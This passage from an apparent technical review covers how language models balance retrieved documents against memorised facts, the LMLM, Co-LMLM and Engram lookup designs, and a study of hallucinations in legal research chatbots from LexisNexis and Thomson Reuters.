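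The model followed false sentences less often when they contradicted well-known facts. For the test where the model had already answered, Jeripity Venkata fitted a curve relating the odds of following the false sentence to the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. For Claude, the odds were proportional to (views + 1)^−0.391, so ten times as many views multiply the odds by about 0.41. If Claude followed a false sentence about an obscure film 90% of the time, the curve would predict about 79% for a film with ten times the views.

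Instructions meant to make a model careful can make this worse. For *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events: one true, one false and one with too little information to answer the question. One instruction told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed correct. Another told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows results for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training data ended.

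| Model and instruction | Gave the false passage's answer | Correct with the true passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, use both sources | 42.7% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.1, check and answer from the passage | 74.8% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini, use both sources | 33.9% | 85.8% |
| o4-mini, check and answer from the passage | 87.0% | 64.2% |

The checking instruction made both results worse. A well-written false passage can look reliable, and once the model accepts it, the instruction prevents it from using its memory to correct the error. With true passages, the model abstained on almost all the questions it no longer answered correctly. A further comparison on 902 newer questions separated the two parts of the instruction. Telling the models to give the passage priority, without asking them to check it, raised the number of false answers. Adding the check lowered that number again in all five models tested,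 so the harm came from the priority rule.

On questions about events after its training data ended, GPT-5.1 gave the false passage's answer 92.0% of the time, even when it could use both the passage and its own memory. It rarely had a correct memory to check the passage against, and people need retrieval most for questions like these.

Models can also substitute their own beliefs for a document's claims when asked to report those claims. An answer that corrects the document without saying so may be correct, but it is not grounded in the document. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude Sonnet reported only 66.7% of documents as written when they contradicted its beliefs. With step-by-step reasoning, the figure fell to 10.3%, often because the model treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

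This resistance depends on the task. Eight models in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed a false document in 95% to 99% of cases when told to answer only from it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that false facts had only a slight effect when models turned structured facts into sentences. With Kimi K3 as the grader, false facts lowered the average rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale. When DeepSeek V4 Pro graded the same outputs, the effect was three to four times as large.

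A model's response may not tell readers that its sources disagreed. Search Engine Journal's *It Was There A Minute Ago* describes an experiment in which an external tool returned wrong answers to questions that small models had just answered correctly. The models kept their correct answers 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. In a separate sample of 120 responses to wrong tool results, none explicitly mentioned the disagreement.

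### Position and length

Older models used evidence best when it was near the question and worst when it was in the middle of a long input. *The Powerless Noise* confirmed this for Llama 2 and MPT. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), distractors lowered the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small model, on one set of multi-step questions by 7.7% when the needed documents were at the beginning and by 11.0% when they were in the middle.

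There is less evidence of a position effect in newer models. Hu and colleagues varied the position of the needed document among outdated ones, as well as the number of outdated documents, and neither significantly changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini. However, the test had only 144 questions, so it could have missed a small effect, and it didn't cover the other kinds of distractor.

Longer inputs made distractors more harmful for Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of distractors that were hard. In inputs of 4,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard and 84.0% when four fifths were. In inputs of 128,000 tokens, it was 87.0%, 72.5% and 62.5%. The first tenth caused more than half of the drop in accuracy in the long inputs, so a filter that removes most of the hard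 distractors but leaves a few may help less than expected.

Order matters more when passages contradict each other. In *MisleadQA*, the models chose the false answer in 3.9% of cases when the correct passage came first and 38.1% when the false passage did. The question came before both passages, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being first from the effect of being closer to the question. Many systems supply documents in the order of the retriever's ranking, so a false document at the top could have the same advantage, at least with small models like these.

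### Competition inside the network

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to write, and a feed-forward part, which researchers associate with stored facts. Both update a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and the network uses the final list to compute a score for every possible next token. A retrieved document and a stored fact can therefore raise the scores of different answers.

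Suppose the document adds 3 to the score of its answer and memory adds 2 to the score of a different answer. If these are the only two candidates and their scores are otherwise equal, the document's answer has a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73%. If the fact is better known and memory adds 4, the probability falls to about 27%. This would fit the finding that models resist false statements about popular subjects more often.

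Researchers have found some of the components involved. Jeripity Venkata summarises work from 2024 that identified "memory heads", which mainly promote remembered facts, and "context heads", which mainly promote information from the supplied text. In 2025, researchers traced failures to follow a document to heads that lose the copied information and to feed-forward parts that overwrite it with remembered facts, and tested these causes by intervening in the network.

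The labels are only approximate. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The effects of several interventions also didn't simply add up, unlike in the example above. Turning off a particular "memory head" is therefore not a reliable way to make a model follow its documents.

### Remedies and their costs

Some methods make the generator defer to the supplied text. *FIDES* (2026) does this as the model chooses each token. Its tests replace facts in a passage with false ones and score whether the answer follows the edited version. Because the test supplies the passage, a failure must come from the generator rather than the retriever. But a model that repeated every false document would get a perfect score. Deference makes answers more grounded, but it makes them more correct only if the documents are more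 reliable than the model's memory.

Lai and Huang tried the opposite instruction, which warns of misleading passages and tells the model to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, this warning restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking instruction had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. On the 902 newer questions, o4-mini gave fewer false answers with the warning than with the checking instruction, but it lost just as much accuracy with true passages.

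Neither source deserves priority in every case. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that when memory and search results conflicted, memory was right 47.4% of the time. Always following the search results would therefore be right at most 52.6% of the time. The paper argues for a prior, an advance estimate of how reliable the text is in a particular application. If the text is right with probability π and memory with probability m, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right, then

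P(text is right) = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + m(1 − π)]

For a recent event in a well-kept database, π might be 0.9 and m only 0.3, so the text has a 95% chance of being right. For a famous fact contradicted by an online forum, π might be 0.7 and m 0.95, so the text has an 11% chance of being right. Both π and m are hard to estimate for a question whose answer nobody has checked.

Another remedy is to filter the documents first. Hu and colleagues had a reasoning model judge whether each document was relevant, met the question's requirements and was reliable. Filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when the documents included redated and false pages and their addresses were visible. With only outdated pages, it lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 62.5%. In the setting with false pages, it lowered the accuracy of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%. Filtering also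 adds a model call before the answer.

Telling models to abstain can also reduce correct answers. Wang, Chu and colleagues told their models to answer only from passages that apply to the question and to abstain otherwise. When the models had only a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity, wrong answers of all kinds fell from 31.0% to 15.2%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. The models lost about three correct answers for each wrong one the instruction prevented. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good. The ratio would be better on questions that the models couldn't already answer from memory. Even when the models had only the correct passage, the instruction lowered accuracy across all 959 questions from 98.7% to 91.3%.

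## Language models trained to look facts up instead of memorising them

A RAG system adds documents to a model that has already memorised many facts, and the documents can contradict those facts. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to keep specific facts out of the weights. Their Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) learns from the start of training to query a database for names, dates and places. It is the database model described earlier, which the team first called a Large Memory Language Model.

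### Marking the facts

The database stores "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" as the entity "Napoleon", the relation "Birth Date" and the value "August 15, 1769". The model trains on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, too many for people to annotate by hand, so OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated a small sample. The team used that sample to train a cheaper annotator, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, which annotated the rest. This produced 54.6 million database entries about 9.5 million entities.

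GPT-4o had the whole passage as input when marking it, so it sometimes placed a lookup before the text had made clear what to look up. A model that writes from left to right can't learn to make such a lookup. To remove these cases, the team used another model to score the lookups in the sample and discarded the 10% that were hardest for that model to predict.

### One sentence in training

The annotator inserts a lookup into the sentence just before the fact. The training program then computes the loss, the total penalty that training reduces, from only some parts of the result.

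| Part of the training text, in order | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
| Napoleon, Birth Date | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 (the database value) | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No |
| August 15, 1769 (the original words) | Yes |

In symbols, the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ · log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

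where mₜ is 0 for the database value and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. Engineers call this loss masking.

The date in the original sentence still counts towards the training loss, but the same date is already in the model's input, so the model can copy it. Suppose an ordinary model has not learned Napoleon's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Its loss for the day is −log(1/365), or about 5.9, and training reduces this by storing the date in the weights. A model that copies the date with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of only 0.01, so training does little to store the date in its weights. The model still learns the query, and with it the general fact that people have birth dates.

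### The same sentence in use

When the trained model writes "Napoleon was born on", its most probable next token should be the marker that opens a lookup. It might then write the query "Napoleon, Birthday". A program computes the query's embedding and finds the entry with the most similar embedding, here "Napoleon, Birth Date". If the similarity is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the program inserts the entry's value and the model continues from there. Otherwise the program returns "unknown".

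Approximate matching lets the model use different words from the annotator. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it worked better than restricting the model to queries that exist in the database, which lowered the larger model's biography score from 31.9% to 23.5%. But an entry only has to be similar enough to the query to pass the threshold. If the right entry is missing, the program could return a wrong one, because "Napoleon, Mother" is also fairly close to "Napoleon, Birth Date".

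### Factual accuracy

Zhao and colleagues compared LMLM with a standard model of the same size and design, trained on the same text without lookups. FactScore splits a generated biography into individual claims and measures the share that a trusted reference source supports. In T-REx, the model has to supply the missing end of a factual statement. The PopQA questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month.

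| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 382 million | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| LMLM, database switched off | 382 million | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3% | 67.3% | 29.4% |

The FactScore figures include a penalty for short biographies, so some are slightly lower than those given earlier. On either measure, LMLM nearly matched Llama 2, but only about 11 of the 34 claims in its typical biography had support.

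The largest gain was on PopQA, where LMLM beat even Llama 3.1. A fact that the training text rarely mentions still gets a database entry. LMLM's T-REx score fell well below the standard model's when the database was switched off, which is good evidence that masking kept many facts out of the weights. It still scored 38.5%, so masking didn't keep all of them out, although the model could have guessed some answers from the wording.

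During the tests, the team also helped the model decide when to look something up. For biographies, they added 5 to the score of the marker that opens a lookup, which multiplies its odds against any other token by e⁵, or about 148. For T-REx, they forced a lookup at the blank. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model can do with lookups than of whether it would make them unprompted.

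LMLM also predicted unseen Wikipedia text better than the standard model, with a perplexity of 6.3 against 7.7. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 7.7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.7 equally likely tokens. LMLM's perplexity drops to 5.2 if every lookup returns the right value, so bad queries and bad matches account for the difference. Here too, the test fixed the positions of the lookups.

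### Editing and deleting facts

Any external store makes facts easier to update. LMLM should also be less likely to override a new value than an ordinary model given a retrieved document, because its weights hold fewer memorised facts that could conflict with it.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model must forget 5% of them. A statistical test then compares its answers on the forgotten material with those of a model that never trained on it. A p-value above 0.05 counts as success, because it means the test found no significant difference between the two. A separate "utility" score measures how well the model still answers other questions.

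| Model or method | Utility | p-value for forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forgotten facts (target) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NPO (further training to forget) | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (further training to forget) | 0.58 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| LMLM built on Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| LMLM, 382 million parameters | 0.43 | 0.70 |

SimNPO preserved the model's other abilities but didn't make it forget, while NPO made it forget but damaged those abilities. Deleting database entries was the only change made to LMLM, and it didn't lower the model's utility. The 382-million-parameter model scored 0.43 on utility because it was weaker to start with. Utility scores are also only roughly comparable between LMLM and the other methods, because part of the score uses token probabilities and LMLM's reference answers contain lookups.

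TOFU is an easy test of deletion from a database because GPT-4o had annotated the whole set and the team knew exactly which entries to delete. In ordinary text, the same fact may appear under several names or relations, and the annotator may miss a mention, in which case the model stores the fact in its weights as usual. Fully deleting someone's personal data means removing all of these copies.

### The comparison with RAG

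In the 2025 version of the paper, LMLM scored higher than RAG on FactScore (23.9% against 20.1%), while RAG scored higher on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). But the "Standard" row in that comparison contains the scores of OpenAI's ready-made GPT-2, 15.2% on FactScore and 28.4% on T-REx. The team's own standard model of that size, trained on the same Wikipedia text as LMLM, had scored 14.4% and 44.9%. RAG therefore ran on a model with different training from LMLM's, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the lookup method from the effect of the training text.

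The 2026 version labels the baseline correctly and adds PopQA, on which LMLM scored 52.0% and RAG 37.5%. RAG has a large lead on T-REx because the test's statements come word for word from Wikipedia, and a search of Wikipedia often returns the exact sentence that the model has to complete.

### How lookups go wrong

Zhao and colleagues show sample biographies of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura. One standard model wrote that Ko Itakura was an ancient settlement, and the other that it was a pop album. LMLM first looked up his "Position", received "center-back, defensive midfielder", and then wrote about a footballer.

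Later lookups worked less well. The 382-million-parameter LMLM requested "Joined Club Year", received the name of a club, "Kawasaki Frontale", and wrote 2013 from its own weights. The smaller LMLM received the same club name instead of a date and wrote July 30, 2015. Neither date came from the database, and at most one can be right. The fault is easy to find in the lookup record, but the finished biography gives the date with no sign that the lookup failed.

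If the annotator makes a mistake, a false entry can end up in the database, and the model will then copy it. The model's answer will be grounded in the database but incorrect.

The three-part format excludes explanations and is also a poor fit for some simple facts. A condition such as "until 1804" has to go into the relation or the value, and the next query may not mention it.

Questions that take several steps are even harder, and Zhao and colleagues place them outside the system's current scope. To say where Napoleon's mother was born, the model must first look up her name and then use it in a second query. If it queries "Napoleon's mother, Birthplace" in one step, the closest entry may be Napoleon's own birthplace.

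### Co-LMLM: vector queries and free text

Some of these problems come from having to express every query and fact as a short label. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), a successor to LMLM, removed that requirement. Its database stores phrases copied exactly from the training documents, each with a link to its source. The annotator only marks where a phrase begins and ends, so it can't invent a value. The same Wikipedia text yielded about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million for a rebuilt version of the original LMLM.

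When the model reaches a fact, it now produces a single marker instead of writing a query in words. The program uses the network's internal vector, or list of numbers, at that point as the query. This vector can reflect all the preceding text, including which of several people called Napoleon the text is about. The program finds the closest stored vector and inserts the phrase stored with it.

To make these vectors useful, a second annotator writes a question for each marked phrase, such as "When was Napoleon born?" Training brings the vector f at the fact close to the vector q of its own question and moves it away from those of other questions. It does this by raising the probability

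P(right question) = exp(f · q / 0.07) / Σ exp(f · qₖ / 0.07)

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current training batch. With only two questions and inner products of 0.8 for the right one and 0.6 for the wrong one, this probability is already about 95%. The small divisor makes training sensitive to slight differences. The penalty for this task counts a quarter as much as the one for predicting text, which still leaves out the marked facts.

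The table shows results for models with 360 million parameters. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 difficult questions with short, undisputed answers. "Web" means the model trained mainly on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, but all lookups in the table use the Wikipedia database.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA | TriviaQA | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, web | 1.3% | 18.9% | 18.6% | 50.5% |
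| Rebuilt LMLM, Wikipedia | 5.6% | 26.6% | 15.6% | 47.4% |
| Co-LMLM, Wikipedia | 21.2% | 46.5% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| Co-LMLM, web | 21.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM, web, lookups off | 0.5% | 17.3% | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| Standard, web, with RAG | 15.3% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM, web, with RAG | 27.8% | 51.8% | 48.8% | 86.5% |

Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That is remarkable for such a small model, but SimpleQA Verified is a test of parametric memory, and those models answered without a database. The score also gives no credit for declining to answer. A fairer comparison is the standard model with RAG, which was trained on the same web text and reached 15.3%. Co-LMLM did better than RAG on the two tests with the most obscure facts and worse on the other two. Combining them gave the best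 result on every test, though it barely beat RAG alone on T-REx.

Co-LMLM's gain over the original LMLM is harder to judge on PopQA. The rebuilt LMLM scored 26.6%, but Zhao and colleagues had reported 50.8% for their similar-sized model on the same 1,399 questions. They had turned each question into a statement for the model to complete, which suits a model trained only on Wikipedia. Part of Co-LMLM's lead may therefore come from handling questions better. On biographies, the rebuilt LMLM scored 22.9% and Co-LMLM scored 34.2%, so about two thirds of Co-LMLM's claims still lacked support.

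### Errors that remain in Co-LMLM

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of the web-trained model's PopQA answers, of which 45 were wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned the wrong phrase. In 12, the model never looked up the fact it needed, and in one, it received the right phrase but failed to use it. A model is much less likely to misread a short phrase than a long document, so most of the remaining errors come from retrieval.

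Lookups for the director of a film called *The Photo* returned a cinematographer and then a photography magazine. When asked for the author of *Rage*, the model answered Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books share the title, so no retriever could reliably identify the intended one.

On PopQA, forcing the model to look something up before every answer corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong, raising the score by 2.7 points. On SimpleQA Verified, it raised the score from 21.7% to 27.6%, so much of the model's difficulty is in deciding when to look something up.

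The annotators also made mistakes. Claude Opus 5 checked 790 annotations, and the researchers reviewed part of that check. Of these annotations, 76.1% were completely right. The annotators missed only 19 of 723 real facts, but they often marked things that weren't facts or marked too much or too little of a phrase. Some generated questions included information that the model was supposed to look up, and training on them can put that information into the weights.

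Co-LMLM's vector queries are also harder to inspect than the original LMLM's text queries. In the original, an engineer can read "Joined Club Year" and see that a club name is the wrong kind of answer. Co-LMLM's record shows the returned phrase and its source, but the query is a list of numbers. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes its queries as plain English questions. It was less accurate than the vector version, scoring only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified, and took 13 times as long to form each query.

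Free text may also make deletion harder. Every marked mention of a birth date creates its own entry, so deleting one leaves the others available. Co-LMLM passed the TOFU test by deleting entries, but the researchers again knew which ones to delete.

### Engram: a lookup inside the network

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses lookups for a different purpose, to free a model's early layers for other work. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a large table of learned vectors that a language model reads from at every token. Ordinary models use several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. Engram is meant to supply such familiar combinations directly.

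At each position, the program takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. Nearly 10¹⁵ three-token sequences are possible, too many for each to have its own row in a table. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into a row number, therefore assigns many sequences to the same row. The program uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share rows in all the others. It then joins the vectors from the selected rows into one long vector.

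The network then decides how much of this vector to use. It compares its current internal state h with a vector k computed from the table's output and calculates a gate

α = σ(h · k / √d)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, d is the length of the vectors, and both vectors are first rescaled. If the words usually form a name but mean something else in this text, α can fall towards 0 and the memory has little effect. Otherwise the network adds the retrieved information to its internal state.

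Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. They removed 17 of the 72 experts and used the freed parameters for the table. The original and modified models each had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. They trained both on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
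|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (less common facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

Reasoning improved more than factual recall, and PopQA scores hardly changed. This fits the idea that the table frees layers for other work. By one similarity measure, the fifth layer of the Engram model resembled about the twelfth layer of the other model.

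The table holds much of the model's factual knowledge. When the researchers switched off its output, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Part of the drop may come from the sudden change, since the model had never trained without the table, but the difference between the two kinds of test is still large.

But nobody can read these facts, because a row contains only numbers, with no statement or source. Changing a row also affects every other sequence that shares it. The addresses don't correspond to facts either. If each word is one token, the last three tokens of "Napoleon was born on" are "was born on", which lead to the same rows whoever the sentence is about. Information about Napoleon has to enter earlier, at his name, and pass through the network's other layers before the model can produce a date.

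Engram's advantage is efficiency. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the vectors before the network uses them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. This slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by only 2.8%.

### Language skill without facts

LMLM and Co-LMLM depend on the idea that a model can learn to use language well without memorising many specific facts. Zhao and colleagues tested this by moving 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the marked facts to the database, starting with those that a standard model found hardest to learn. Moving more facts improved perplexity and factual accuracy, while scores on language-understanding tests stayed about the same.

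Those language tests were a weak check because both models scored close to random guessing and so had little ability to lose. The 382-million-parameter LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model 37.7%, when guessing would give 30.7%. Co-LMLM provides better evidence because its scores were much further above guessing. The version trained on web text averaged 55.1% on the same five tests, and its standard counterpart averaged 55.0%. The results varied by subject, with Co-LMLM 2.3 points ahead on one set of commonsense questions and 2.3 points behind on school science. When both models were trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM was 1.2 points behind on average.

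All of these models still contain some factual knowledge. Zhao and colleagues distinguish specific facts, such as the name of Napoleon's mother, from common knowledge, such as the fact that he had a mother. Common knowledge stays in the weights, and the model needs it to form a query. The experiments therefore support only the conclusion that small models can do without memorising many names, dates and places and lose little on simple language tests.

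The experiments were also small. The largest model that either team trained from scratch in this way had 382 million parameters, and the largest training set had 90 billion tokens. The billion-parameter LMLM in the deletion test started from an ordinary Llama model that had already learned language and facts together. Engram is far larger, but it keeps its facts in learned parameters, so its results don't show whether training models to look facts up works at larger scale.

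The language tests use short multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and elementary science. A doctor who connects a rash, a recent trip and a new medicine has to remember something about all three before knowing what to look up. A model with few memorised facts may never make the right query, even if the database contains the answer.

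## Legal research tools that answer from a closed library

Many of the systems described so far took their facts from Wikipedia or the open web. Legal publishers maintain their libraries more carefully. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their databases hold court decisions, statutes and regulations, with markers on decisions that later courts have overturned. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the two companies launched chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation and search only these databases.

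LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", and one of its executives said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". Lawyers had good reason to want such tools, because courts had already punished some of them for citing cases that ChatGPT invented.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), first releasing their results in 2024. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw search court decisions and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. For comparison, the team asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents to search.

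The 202 questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, including bar exam questions and questions about legal doctrines
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the place or date, such as points on which federal appeals courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
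- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The team preregistered the study by publicly filing the questions before running them, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results came out, so the team tested that tool in late May 2024, at least a month after the others.

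### What counted as a hallucination

Members of the team with legal training graded every answer by hand. The question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage illustrates their grading scheme. The Supreme Court decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that it does. *Miranda v. Arizona* is about a different subject, police questioning.

| Answer | Source cited | Grade | Counted as |
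|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes | None | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| Refusal or irrelevant reply | Any or none | Refusal | Incomplete |

An answer counted as incorrect if it contained any false statement, even one irrelevant to the question. A true but incomplete answer counted as correct.

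In computer science, a claim is grounded if the supplied document supports it. Magesh and colleagues also required the source to be the governing law. Suppose a tool states a Texas rule correctly but cites an Ohio decision that contains the same rule. The Ohio decision supports the statement but doesn't bind a Texas court, so the answer would be misgrounded and count as hallucinated.

A fourth reviewer, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them. That is good agreement for legal work, but it leaves enough disagreement that a difference of a few points between tools means little.

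### Results

| System | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| GPT-4, closed-book | 49% | 43% | 8% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none had a rate near zero. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 131 accurate answers and Ask Practical Law AI only 40. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. By that measure, only Lexis+ AI was clearly more reliable than a model with no library. Much of the other two tools' apparent advantage came from giving fewer complete answers.

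The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4. The team instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages refusals, but gave the legal tools only the question. They also deliberately chose hard questions, so the percentages don't estimate how often a lawyer would encounter a hallucination in ordinary use.

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI's error rate would rise from 21% to about 31% at Westlaw's length. That is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

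The counts for each task give these hallucination rates by type of question:

| Type of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Place or date matters | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Simple facts | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

The library reduced hallucinations most on questions about simple facts. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the ten questions about who wrote an opinion, while Lexis+ AI and Westlaw hallucinated on none. However, Lexis+ AI gave incomplete answers to seven of those questions, and Westlaw to nine.

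For well-known law, retrieval could be a disadvantage. On 20 questions about established rules, such as the four factors that decide whether copying is fair use, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never and Westlaw nine times. Rules like these appear many times in a model's training data, so it has little need to retrieve them.

Another 20 questions were about how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, for instance by following or overruling it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight of them. The reference answers came from Shepard's, a citation index that LexisNexis publishes, so the company already had this information in a form that a language model didn't need to interpret.

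### Causes of the errors

The tools list the documents they retrieve but don't show which passages reach the generator. Magesh and colleagues therefore inferred the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answer with its list of documents. A hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
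| Source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed more often by choosing the wrong sources than by misinterpreting them. Most of Westlaw's hallucinations came from misinterpreting the sources it found, so improving its search would not prevent them.

Some searches failed because unrelated legal terms had similar wording. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Other searches failed because the question required legal analysis first. One question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the issue was negligence, which a lawyer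 would have identified before searching.

Reading errors often arose because a court's opinion contains more than its holding, which is the court's decision on a legal question and the part that later courts may have to follow. An opinion also sets out the facts, the arguments on both sides and sometimes a lower court's ruling that the judges go on to reverse. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In four of the ten Westlaw errors that the team published in detail, the tool gave the opposite of the actual holding.

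### Authority, jurisdiction and date

Unlike an encyclopedia, whose editors delete statements they know are wrong, a legal library keeps overturned decisions because lawyers still need to consult them. It also holds decisions from many courts that don't bind one another. A document in it can therefore be authentic and accurately quoted but useless for the question at hand. Text similarity is a poor guide to which documents are useful, since a decision and the later one that overrules it discuss the same subject in much the same words.

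Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on car searches as current law, citing the case that had overturned it. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land, citing the state supreme court decision that struck it down. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, it cited a case about deadlines in tax court. Westlaw's tool wrote that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

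Westlaw's tool also repeated rules from overturned decisions without citing any source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes a statement first, then adds citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, the claim stays in the answer without the citation that would have alerted the reader to the error.

### A real case by a judge who never existed

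The team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, so the right response was that the library contained none.

The search returned its closest match anyway, *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal court in Virginia. It probably matched because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the order used the word "judge" nine times in only about 900 words. No later step rejected the order for having a different author. The generator received it along with a question that assumed Wilgarten had written notable opinions, and wrote that *Luther v. Locke* was one of them.

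Its summary also mentioned an appeal against "Judge Ellis's decision", which doesn't fit the claim that Wilgarten wrote the opinion. Judge Brinkema wrote it, about an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. The opinion was hardly notable either, since the court never published it and only one decision outside the same dispute has cited it.

The main test included two questions about Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both, while closed-book GPT-4 hallucinated on neither. Two questions are far too few to estimate a hallucination rate, but the results show that a retriever can cause an error that a model without one avoids.

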